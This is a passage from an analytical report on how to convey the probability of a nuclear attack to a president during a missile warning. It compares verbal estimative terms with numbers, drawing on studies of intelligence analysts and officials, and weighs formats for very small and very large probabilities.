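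His division of labor doesn't make clear who should set the base rate, because he expected the data to outweigh it. The software is a poor choice because it has no record of nuclear attacks to learn from, and a number hidden in its code or training data is hard to challenge. Intelligence analysts know much more about an adversary's intentions. Edwards noted that no formula could give the probability that Russia would launch 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour. But analysts can also be wrong. In 1941, they kept naming Thailand, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies as likely targets after the evidence, by Blum and Paté-Cornell's reckoning, had shifted strongly toward American forces.

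A president may know things that the analysts do not, such as what an adversary said in a private call an hour earlier. But a few minutes into a warning is a bad time to come up with a base rate, and the president might also count the same evidence twice. This would happen if the analysts had already raised the base rate because of a crisis and the president then found the alarm more believable because of the same crisis.

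The most workable arrangement is probably for analysts to set base rates in advance for calm, tense and crisis conditions, and to record what evidence each one already includes. The software would report only the likelihood ratio and any known links between the sensors. The president would see which base rate went into the final probability and could ask for the result with a different one.

Whether a false alarm or a missed attack is the worse mistake is a political judgment. Blum and Paté-Cornell want the analyst to adopt the leader's preferences when deciding whether to warn, which is possible only if the leader has stated them. Edwards listed such judgments among the tasks that people should complete ahead of time. A president who has never considered how certain to be before launching will have to decide during the alarm or accept the threshold already in the procedures.

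## Stating the probability in words

Governments have mostly used estimative terms, words such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", to tell leaders how probable an attack is. American intelligence officers have argued about these terms since March 1951, when a National Intelligence Estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for it, what odds the phrase was meant to convey (Kent, 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*). Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds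 they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

The board's members had agreed on a phrase but had different probabilities in mind, and nobody noticed until an outsider asked. If they had used a number, they would have found the disagreement while drafting.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take 6 points; "probable" meant 75 percent; "chances about even" meant 50 percent; "probably not" meant 30 percent; and "almost certainly not" meant 7 percent, give or take 5 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

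Kent also found that aerial photograph interpreters used words of probability differently. They called an explanation "possible" when they thought it more likely than any other they had considered, which he would have called "probable". Their "probable" was close to his "almost certain". A warning center could have the same problem if a briefing used a sensor crew's technical terms and the audience understood them in the everyday sense.

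A survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal covered 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently gave the expressions lower probabilities than the analysts did, as the chairman had.

### The official scales

Intelligence agencies returned to Kent's idea after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq. *Words or numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2020) reports that virtually all the organizations that adopted a policy on stating probability chose a list of words tied to numerical ranges. The American list is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. Britain's is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).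 NATO has a shorter list in its 2016 intelligence doctrine.

| Term | United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (UK: remote chance) | 1–5% | above 0 to 5% | – |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance (UK: realistic possibility) | 45–55% | 40% to just under 50% | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% |
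| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | above 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95% to just under 100% | – |

The same estimate can have a different name on each of the three scales. A 42 percent chance of attack is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and an "even chance" on NATO's. An 85 percent chance is "very likely" on the American scale but only "likely" on NATO's. The British bands are approximate and have gaps between them, and a chance of exactly 50 percent falls in one of these gaps, so it has no term. Allies share missile warning, so an officer trained on one scale may well brief someone who learned another.

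"Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. Dhami (2018) notes in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* that the head of a Canadian military intelligence unit did ban it, on the grounds that it combines two statements of probability.

These scales were written for intelligence reports. ICD 203 applies to what the intelligence agencies produce, and its probability terms do not include the "high confidence" that NORAD's commander reports. A president could therefore read "very likely" in an intelligence report and hear "high confidence" in a missile warning on the same day, with no official table that relates the two terms.

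### How people use and understand the terms

Dhami showed 26 analysts from a British intelligence organization a series of circles that ranged from 0 to 100 percent black in steps of ten, and asked them to put into words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. The analysts used 145 distinct phrases. "Likely" covered 60 to 80 percent, "unlikely" 10 to 40 percent, and "possible" 10 to 60 percent. Nobody used "almost no chance" or "realistic possibility", although both appear in official scales. The sample was small, but everyone could see the true odds, so the variation came only from the choice of words. Analysts describing a real crisis would also disagree about the odds.

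*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) points out that official scales differ greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them. In work that Dhami summarizes, Ho and colleagues asked 61 Canadian and British analysts how well various percentages fitted each official term. The analysts ranked the terms in much the same order as the scales, but attached different numbers to them. Ho and colleagues recommend building scales from answers like these, so that the official meaning of each term is close to what people already take it to mean.

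Two large experiments tested whether readers understand the terms as intended, and whether showing them the scale helps. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each with "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" in it, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets beside the word.

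The other experiment tested NATO's scale on 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. They read that an analyst considered it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die). Some saw only the word, some saw the word with its probability range, and some saw only the range. Most participants had recently seen NATO's full table and could look at it again before answering.

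The table below gives the share of best estimates that fell inside the official band.

| What readers saw | US scale (Wintle and colleagues) | NATO scale |
|---|---|---|
| Word, no scale available | 59% | – |
| Word, scale available separately | 64% | 40% |
| Word with range beside it | 82% | 69% |
| Range only | – | 69% |

Wintle and colleagues also measured how far each reader's whole range overlapped with the official one. If a reader thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points between 1 and 20, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with the word alone, 39 percent with the linked table and 66 percent with the range in brackets. This measure is somewhat harsh because readers also score lower if their range is correct but narrower than the official one.

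A separate table helped little because only 47 percent of the people who had a link to it ever clicked, and those who did used the table for about two sentences out of eight. A president on an emergency call is even less likely to consult one.

In the NATO experiment, readers who saw only the word typically put both "likely" and "unlikely" at about 50 percent. About 37 percent of them answered within one percentage point of 50, compared with 6 percent of those who saw only the range. Many of the people who answered near 50 may have meant "I don't know". The forecast concerned "half" of the civilians, which could have suggested 50, but readers who saw only the range read the same sentence and seldom answered near 50.

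Wintle and colleagues' participants distinguished the words better, putting "unlikely" at 29 percent and "likely" at 73 percent on average, so it would be wrong to conclude that people generally cannot tell the two apart. These participants had signed up to hear about a research project, however, and may have been more attentive than a paid online panel. In both experiments, readers understood the intended probability much better when its range was next to the word. In the NATO experiment, adding the word to the range brought no measurable benefit over the range alone.

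The bracketed range in "likely (55–80 percent)" defines the word "likely", but a reader could easily think the analyst's own estimate runs from 55 to 80 percent. An analyst who is almost sure that the chance is 60 percent would have to use the same phrase.

None of these participants were leaders. The closest historical case is from 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro would work. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* recounts that they told him it had a "fair chance". When a forecasting firm asked people at a workshop what probability that phrase meant, their answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60 percent.

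### Words that point toward or away from an attack

Two phrases can state the same probability but draw a listener's attention to different possibilities. Psychologists call this directionality. An officer could describe a 10 percent probability of attack by saying "there is some chance that this is an attack" or "it is doubtful that this is an attack." The first phrase focuses the listener on the attack, and the second on the other explanations.

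Teigen (2025) describes an early demonstration in which one forecaster thought it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another thought it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. He then told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the first, who had used the positive phrase, even though most of the first group took that phrase to mean a lower probability.

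Directionality can also change decisions. In an experiment cited by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. In four more recent experiments, each with 201 to 696 participants, people interpreted a financial expert's low-probability forecasts more pessimistically when they were given in words rather than equivalent numbers. In another set of experiments, however, readers treated such phrases mainly as information about probability and seemed less influenced by their direction.

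In the official scales, most of the terms below the middle are negative, and those above it are positive. A 30 percent chance that missiles are on their way is "unlikely" on all three scales. Kent wrote in 1964 that calling an important 30 percent chance "improbable" would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended. "It is unlikely that this is an attack" could lead a president to put off precautions that a 30 percent chance would easily justify. If the estimate rose from 44 to 56 percent, the American term would move two steps, from "unlikely" to "likely", and the change might sound like a reversal.

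An officer could also deliberately influence a decision by choosing a term that stresses either the chance that something is true or the chance that it isn't. Dhami and Mandel observe in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that probability terms can implicitly shape what the receiver thinks and does. Without misstating the evidence, an officer who favors waiting can say "not certain" and one who favors acting can say "quite possible". A standard list of terms limits this freedom only if people keep to it when they speak.

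In experiments by Mislavsky and Gaertig, discussed in Teigen's *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), people who combined two verbal forecasts reached more extreme estimates than people who combined two numerical ones. Two advisers who each say "rather likely" may leave the listener thinking "quite likely". That shift is reasonable only if the advisers' evidence is independent, and the phrase doesn't indicate whether it is. Teigen argues that a phrase's direction, meaning whether it points towards or away from the event happening, matters as well as the level of probability. If so, two reports of "some chance" of an attack could alarm a listener more than either adviser intended.

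### The same word for a worse event

People also tend to infer a higher probability from the same word when the event is more serious. Medical researchers have found this effect with more severe conditions. Dhami reports a military example from Mandel (2015), in which analysts and students gave higher numbers to the same terms when the terms described an operation failing than when they described it succeeding.

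One explanation is tact. Dhami and Mandel note that people use probability terms to save face, and a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor is softening bad news. A president could suspect the same of a general. The worse the event, the more reason the listener has to suspect this.

The NATO experiment found no difference in how people interpreted forecasts about civilians surviving and forecasts about civilians dying. Both versions described the same outcome, because if half of a group survives, the other half dies. The experiment therefore tested how wording affects interpretation, but it did not compare a minor event with a catastrophe.

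It is hard to predict whether a leader would read a probability word in a nuclear warning as too high or too low. The severity of an attack could make "unlikely" suggest a higher probability, while its rarity could have the opposite effect, because listeners may also adjust a word to how common they think the event is. Kent's chairman and the policy officers in the 1964 survey understood the terms as lower probabilities than the analysts intended, even when the subject was war. An officer who chose a stronger or weaker word to compensate would be guessing at both the size and the direction of the error.

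### No words for very small chances

Each official scale has at most one term for probabilities near zero. The British "remote chance" runs from just above 0 to about 5 percent, so it covers both a 1 in 100 and a 1 in a million chance of attack. NATO's "highly unlikely" covers everything below 10 percent. The American scale starts at 1 percent, so it has no term for 1 in a million. An analyst who had to choose one would probably say "almost no chance", which is also the correct term for 1 in 100. Kent's table also had no term between "impossibility" and about 2 percent.

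For most intelligence questions, the lack of separate terms for very small probabilities hardly matters. A minister who wants to know whether a foreign government will fall this year can treat 1 percent and 0.0001 percent alike. In missile warning, however, much of the useful information is in that range. The single peacetime alarm in the earlier example raised the probability of attack from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100, a ten-thousandfold increase, but the British term would be "remote chance" both before and after. A leader might want to disperse bombers or move to a safe place at a probability of 0.1 percent, but no official term would show when the estimate had passed that point.

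The problem is just as serious at the other end of the scale. "Almost certain" starts at 95 percent, which leaves a 1 in 20 chance that there is no attack. Two independent alarms in a crisis could reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000. A president willing to launch only above 99 percent could not tell from the words whether the estimate was that high.

Agencies could add more terms, and Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for the most extreme ranges, such as 0 to 1 percent. But participants in their study personally interpreted "almost no chance" as a higher probability than ICD 203 assigns it, and "almost certainly" as a lower one. A new phrase such as "extremely remote" would probably also be read as less extreme than intended. Wintle and colleagues also warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven categories. Covering the range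 from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million in tenfold steps would take several more terms that would all sound alike.

Officials already use numbers for rare events elsewhere. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment generally includes an event only if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will occur in the next year (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). The top of the "remote chance" band is 5,000 times that threshold.

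### The case for words

The UK government says it states probabilities in words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent could make them seem more precise than they are. Alan Barnes, who promoted numerical probabilities in his Canadian intelligence unit, found that analysts resisted them for similar reasons and also feared that numbers would make it easy for others to grade their performance.

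In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that a seven-step scale is impractical because the best intelligence work is often a quick phone call or email, which leaves no time to use one. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework. The article proposes four broader categories that people would actually use. These might suit everyday analysis, but they would make the problem with rare events worse.

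Speed is a weak reason to use words instead of numbers in missile warning. "Seventy percent" takes about as long to say as "very likely". Deciding on the number takes time, but warning software may already have produced one. To report it in words, an officer would have to convert the number into a word, and the president would have to convert the word back into some idea of the odds. Each conversion takes effort and can introduce an error.

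Several experiments have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Words also do not clearly help listeners with weaker number skills. In both the American and NATO scale experiments, these people were worse at matching the official meanings.

The strongest objection to numbers is false precision. A commander who says "63 percent" on the basis of one sensor and a guessed base rate claims knowledge that nobody has. But saying "about 60 percent" or giving a range avoids most of this problem, and official probability words are already defined by numerical ranges. Vague words can also create a false impression of agreement, as they did on Kent's board. Dhami and Mandel conclude that numbers are better on balance, because training can reduce their drawbacks but words are inherently vague. Whether numbers lead officials to make better decisions is a separate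 question.

Words are still useful alongside the number. A short phrase can specify what the probability refers to, such as "that this is an attack and not a test". The word "possible", in Kent's sense, can identify a danger to which nobody can assign odds.

### When software chooses the words

A program that already has a probability can convert it to an official term by a fixed rule, which would remove the variation that Dhami found among analysts. Readers would still interpret the term differently, and the conversion would discard information, since 56 and 79 percent would both become "likely".

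A language model that writes a report in ordinary prose is less predictable. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief gave ChatGPT the four proposed categories and asked how likely Russia and Ukraine were to reach a peace deal. It answered "Possible (30–50%)". This shows that a model can use a scale it is given, but not whether "possible" would correspond to 30 to 50 percent in a report written without those instructions, or whether the estimate was any good. Dhami's spinner test would be a simple way to check how the model uses such words. Testers could give it known odds, ask it to describe them in words, and see whether it chose the same term each time and whether people understood the term correctly.

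Models also have to interpret the words people use for probability, as the Pentagon's proposed warning software would when processing intelligence reports. If two reports call an attack "possible", but one writer means 10 percent and the other means 60 percent, the software has no reliable way to recover either figure. Any probability it calculates will depend on a guess about what the word meant. Analysts could prevent this by recording a number with each judgment, even if the version for human readers used only words.

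## Stating the probability in numbers

The usual objection to numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. The US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that "assigning precise numerical ratings to such judgments would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to state likelihood. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) calls this worry the illusion of rigor.

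A leader under that illusion might support a risky action on weak evidence, much as a juror might convict because guilt seems probable, without asking how reliable the evidence is. The leader might also give the analysts' opinion too much weight or see no need to wait for more information. A missile warning may depend on one sensor and an assumed base rate, so any of these mistakes could be catastrophic. Friedman and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether stating probabilities in numbers causes these mistakes.

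### Testing the objection on officials

They gave written scenarios to 407 national security officials, 208 at the National War College and 199 at Air University, and to 1,458 people recruited online. A second experiment brought the online total to 3,017. About six in ten of the officials were American lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

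In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers in Syria, and special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Readers saw the chances either in words or as percentages, assigned at random. The last column below gives the usual reading of each word according to a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper.

| Statement | Word version | Number version | Usual reading of the word |
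|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the raid can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS will wound or kill US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will harm civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| ISIS will kill the hostages if the raid fails | Almost certainly | 95% | 86% |

The War College and online groups also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each scenario had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. In the hostage scenario, the stated chance that the hostages were at the compound was 50, 65 and 80 percent, respectively. The Air University group read only the neutral hostage version. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

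| Group and scenario | Change in support for acting when readers saw numbers |
|---|---|
| War College, all scenarios | −0.10 (not significant) |
| War College, neutral hostage version | −0.92 |
| Air University, neutral hostage version | −0.81 |
| Online, all scenarios | −0.45 |
| Online, neutral hostage version | −0.98 |

Numbers made people more willing to wait and did not significantly increase support for acting in any version of any scenario. At Air University, average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The effect was largest in the neutral versions, so numbers did not push people further in the direction the evidence pointed. People who read the numerical versions felt slightly but not significantly more confident in their decisions, so it is unlikely that the numbers had simply confused them.

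The evidence that numeric probabilities make officials more cautious is weaker than the evidence that they don't make officials reckless. Among the War College officials, only one of the nine scenario versions showed a significant effect, and nine tests have a better than one in three chance of producing at least one such result by luck. But the effect appeared in the neutral version of the hostage scenario, where the Air University group showed nearly the same drop. The caution therefore seems real for the hostage rescue, while the evidence for it in the other two scenarios comes from the online respondents.

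The numbers may also have changed what people believed about the mission. A reader who took the words in their usual sense would have put the chance of a successful rescue at about 59 percent (0.69 × 0.85) and the chance of harming civilians at 16 percent. The numerical version gave these chances as 52 and 35 percent, so it described a riskier raid. A scale printed below the text may have led some readers, but probably not all, to take "unlikely" as higher than 16 percent. If these changed beliefs explain part of the effect, numbers do not always encourage caution, because they would correct whatever error the words had caused, in either direction. A president who hears that an attack is "unlikely" and then learns that this means 30 percent might become more willing to act.

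### From the scenarios to a president's screen

The officials in these experiments resemble the officers who would brief a president, and they handled percentages sensibly. That is fairly good evidence against a general ban on numbers. But several features of the scenarios make them a poor guide to a missile warning.

Respondents could always choose to wait, and the hostage scenario included no penalty for delay. A president who waits for more information could lose the silo-based missiles. The experiment cannot show whether respondents would still prefer to wait if they faced such a loss.

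Both versions of the hostage scenario also told readers that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information incomplete, so the experiment tested numbers accompanied by a warning. A screen that shows "attack, 97 percent" without a warning is closer to what critics of numbers fear, and the results do not show that such a screen is safe to use.

The estimates came from people, who used round figures. Software might display 97.3 percent, which would suggest more precision than any analyst in the scenarios claimed. Readers might also trust a machine's figure more or less than a person's.

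Real leaders have sometimes received probabilities as numbers, and in one documented case they mostly ignored them. In 1975, while the United States was trying to broker an agreement between Egypt and Israel, Israel's foreign minister wanted his own analysis of what would follow if the talks failed. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes how 19 experts estimated the probabilities of 22 events, such as all-out war with Syria. When the ministry's director-general read that failure would raise the probability of war with Syria, he replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman thought an extra one-in-ten chance of all-out war was enormous. The minister called the probabilities "interesting" but instead valued a few judgments and arguments that surprised him and made him think harder.

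This is a single case from half a century ago, and the readers faced no immediate deadline. Still, it suggests that a leader may not react to a number at all, which is a different danger from being too impressed by it.

### When people produce the numbers themselves

Numerical estimates did worse in the second experiment by Friedman and colleagues. The War College officials and 1,561 online respondents judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Of the 35 questions, 30 had factual answers and five were forecasts. Some respondents answered in percentages, and others chose from seven terms ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

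People who used percentages gave more extreme answers. Officials who used percentages gave answers that were on average 26 points away from 50, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Their Brier scores (the average squared error) were also 14 percent worse. Among online respondents, the difference in Brier scores was 11 percent. The weakest judges accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. Among people with better than median scores, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words.

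Some of the difference may come from the method. To compare the two groups, the researchers had to convert words into numbers, and they rounded the percentages to match, which removed any benefit from finer distinctions. Other scoring methods gave gaps of 4 to 17 percent. The word "remote" officially covered 0 to 14 percent, but many people would reserve it for much smaller chances. Someone who avoided it for that reason would have looked less overconfident without being a better judge.

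Analysts who use numbers every day may not have this problem. Alan Barnes ran a division of Canada's Privy Council Office that analyzed the Middle East and Africa. His analysts recorded a number behind each probability term, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. Barnes and the psychologist David Mandel compared just over 1,500 of these forecasts, made over about six years, with what had happened. Mandel reported in Policy Options in 2014 that 94 percent of the forecasts, excluding the few at 50–50, were on the right side of 50 percent. The forecasts were very well calibrated, with small errors that were mostly toward underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel thinks analysts were more careful where a mistake would matter more.

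The Canadian case shows that professionals can produce meaningful numerical probabilities about foreign affairs when someone checks the results. It does not show how readers interpret those numbers, because the finished reports gave probabilities only in words.

A president reading a warning would not have to produce a number, but an officer might have to adjust or endorse the machine's figure. The two studies suggest that an untrained officer might go too far toward 0 or 100, while an officer afraid of blame might stay too close to 50. For rare events, the second error exaggerates the danger, as when an officer raises a 1 percent chance of attack to 10 percent to be on the safe side.

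### What rounding costs

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than the analyst's greater conviction. The Cipher Brief article that proposes four broad categories expresses a similar view, and its author expects the categories to make forecasts more accurate.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers gave percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the probability scale into bands, as a list of probability words does, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and measured how much the Brier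 scores worsened.

| Bands | All forecasters | Best 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as on the current US scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, like low, medium and high | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding forecasts to the current US scale barely reduces the average forecaster's accuracy, because the scale's narrow bands at each end preserve most of the information in very low and very high forecasts. Coarser scales reduce accuracy noticeably, especially for the best forecasters, because those forecasters' original errors were so small. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and it does not happen. The squared error is 0.0001. If an editor rounds the forecast to 7 percent, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, the squared error becomes 0.0049, which is 49 times as large.

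These results count against the idea that broader categories improve accuracy. They also partly answer Lowenthal's question. The best forecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, so the difference between 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 was meaningful in their forecasts.

Extreme probabilities are less trustworthy when they come from ordinary forecasters. Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Rounding the lowest and highest forecasts improved the typical result for the whole group but made the best forecasters' results much worse. A machine's very low or very high probabilities are worth showing without rounding only if its record in that range is good.

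The tournament provides little evidence about the rare events that matter in missile warning. When no attack comes, the Brier scores for a forecast of 1 in 100 and a forecast of 1 in a million differ by only 0.0001. A scale could merge the two forecasts without any visible loss of accuracy in a study like this, even though they could warrant very different precautions.

### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

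The DIA, which rejected percentages in 2015, had adopted them in 1976. James Marchio, a longtime evaluator of US intelligence reports, describes this in *If the Weatherman Can* (2014) and, in more detail, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026). Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had repeatedly complained about phrases like "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will". Samuel Wilson, who became the DIA's director that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

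The trial began in January. Analysts put a percentage on selected judgments and added a letter, from A to C, for their confidence in the sources. The DIA then asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the agency's judgments. Readers found the percentages most useful in reports on current events, the kind of intelligence closest to a warning. Few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in its Defense Intelligence Notices.

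With a reply rate of 17 percent, enthusiasts could easily have dominated the responses. Readers reported whether they found the numbers useful, but the survey did not test whether they understood the numbers or made better decisions with them. Confidence would also increase if the illusion-of-rigor objection were correct, and nobody checked whether the judgments deserved the added confidence.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio has found no document explaining why it ended, but several causes seem likely. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had earlier doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". When a CIA research center interviewed 97 producers and users of intelligence for a 1977 study, none cited the numerical experiments as a model.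 Some DIA analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. Another, Don Mathis, blamed a lack of training and the agency's failure to track the accuracy of its judgments.

Mathis's point is probably the most useful for designers of warning software. Without a record of outcomes, a DIA analyst could not show a skeptic that "70 percent" meant anything, and the agency used the numbers only as long as senior officials wanted them. Barnes's division could answer a skeptic because it kept such a record. Warning software could have no record of real attacks, but it would at least need one of its false alarms and of the ordinary launches it identified.

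American policy has since moved partway back toward numbers. The 2015 version of ICD 203 allows analysts to use numbers instead of words. As of September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was considering another revision, which might add color and shading to show how uncertain a judgment is.

### Writing very small probabilities

In the earlier peacetime example, a single alarm raised the probability of attack from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100. There are four obvious ways to write this change.

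| Format | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1 in N | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Odds | 1,000,000 to 1 against | 100 to 1 against |
| Comparison with a normal day | Normal | 10,000 times normal |

The hostage scenario used figures from 35 to 95 percent, so it does not help in choosing between these formats. The Israeli case shows that leaders can dismiss a small number, but it included no comparison of ways to write one. The choice therefore has to depend mainly on the mistakes each format is likely to cause.

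Percentages are familiar and work well from about 1 to 99. Below 1 percent, the reader has to count zeros, and a listener on a poor line has to count them by ear. Software usually stores probabilities as fractions, so 0.01 on a screen may mean 1 percent, and a reader who takes it as 0.01 percent would be wrong by a factor of 100. A display that rounds to whole percentages would show zero for anything below half a percent. Changes stated in percent are also ambiguous. If the probability of war is 20 percent, a "10 percent increase" could take it to 22 percent or to 30 percent.

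"1 in N" avoids the zeros after the decimal point, but a larger N means a smaller chance, so someone in a hurry may read 1 in 1,000 as a higher chance than 1 in 100. Keeping the second number fixed avoids this problem, as in "the chance has gone from 1 in a million to 10,000 in a million". "1 in 100" also leaves unclear what the 100 things are. "Of 100 alarms like this one, about one would be a real attack" is clearer, and it also makes clear that the other 99 would be false.

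Odds are convenient for calculating with Bayes' rule, and they can work in conversation when the chances are close to even, like Kent's 65 to 35 on Yugoslavia. At least four US intelligence estimates in the early 1990s gave bettor's odds or percentages. But odds are best avoided in an emergency call, because a listener who misses the word "against" in "100 to 1 against" could think the speaker meant near certainty rather than a remote chance.

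Comparing the risk with that of a normal day shows that something has changed, which the other formats can hide. Lanir and Kahneman designed their report on a similar principle. They thought changes mattered more than exact values, and they compared the report to cockpit dials, where a pilot needs to notice movement quickly. But "10,000 times the normal risk" sounds like an attack in progress, although the probability is about 1 percent. The comparison also depends on an estimated base rate. The comparison should always appear with the probability itself.

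For a single peacetime alarm, it would probably work best to combine a percentage, a frequency and the normal risk: "About a 1 percent chance of attack. Of 100 alarms like this, one would be real. On a normal day the chance is 1 in a million." The first sentence gives the size of the danger, and the last shows that the alarm still matters. Nobody appears to have tested such a message on officials, though a test would be cheap.

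Probabilities close to 100 percent need similar care. It is better to state the chance that there is no attack, because 99 and 99.999 percent look similar even though the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100 at the first and 1 in 100,000 at the second. The figure should also be no more extreme than the evidence allows. In the earlier crisis example, two alarms gave 99.999 percent if the sensors were fully independent and 99 percent if the second sometimes repeated the first one's false alarms. Since nobody can confirm that sensors are fully independent, "at least a 1 in 100 chance that this is false" would be closer to what the evidence supports than "1 in 100,000".

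### A word beside the number

Many reform proposals combine words and numbers. Friedman and colleagues suggest adding numbers to ordinary verbal descriptions, so that an analyst would write "likely, about 70 percent". Giving the analyst's estimate, rather than the word's official range, preserves accuracy that rounding would lose, and readers who prefer words can still use them. A number would also have helped in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs used "fair chance" of success in Cuba to mean about 30 percent and Kennedy took it as favorable.

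During a missile warning, a president who first heard "almost no chance" or "remote chance", the official terms for 1 percent, might stop listening before the number. For probabilities below about 5 percent, it would be safer to leave out the official term and say what the number refers to, as in "a 1 percent chance that this is an attack, and not a test launch or a sensor fault". In the middle of the scale, the official term does less harm, provided the number comes first.

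## Saying how solid the estimate is: confidence ratings and ranges

Suppose two missile warnings each put the probability of attack at 30 percent. One comes from infrared satellites alone, and radar data due in a few minutes will either raise the figure to 90 percent or lower it to 2 percent. The other comes after every sensor has reported. The missiles are real, but their course is consistent with either a test or an attack, and no information due in the next ten minutes is likely to move the figure by more than a percentage point. Waiting makes sense in the first case and would achieve almost nothing in the second, but a president who hears only "30 percent" cannot tell them apart.

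In the satellite-only warning, today's 30 percent must equal the average of the figures that could replace it, weighted by how likely each is. If officers expected the figure to rise on average, they should already have raised it. The chance that radar pushes it to 90 percent is therefore about 32 percent. In 1,000 such warnings, 300 would be attacks, and the radar would sort them like this:

| Probability after the radar report | Warnings | Real attacks | No attack |
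|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 318 | 286 | 32 |
| 2% | 682 | 14 | 668 |

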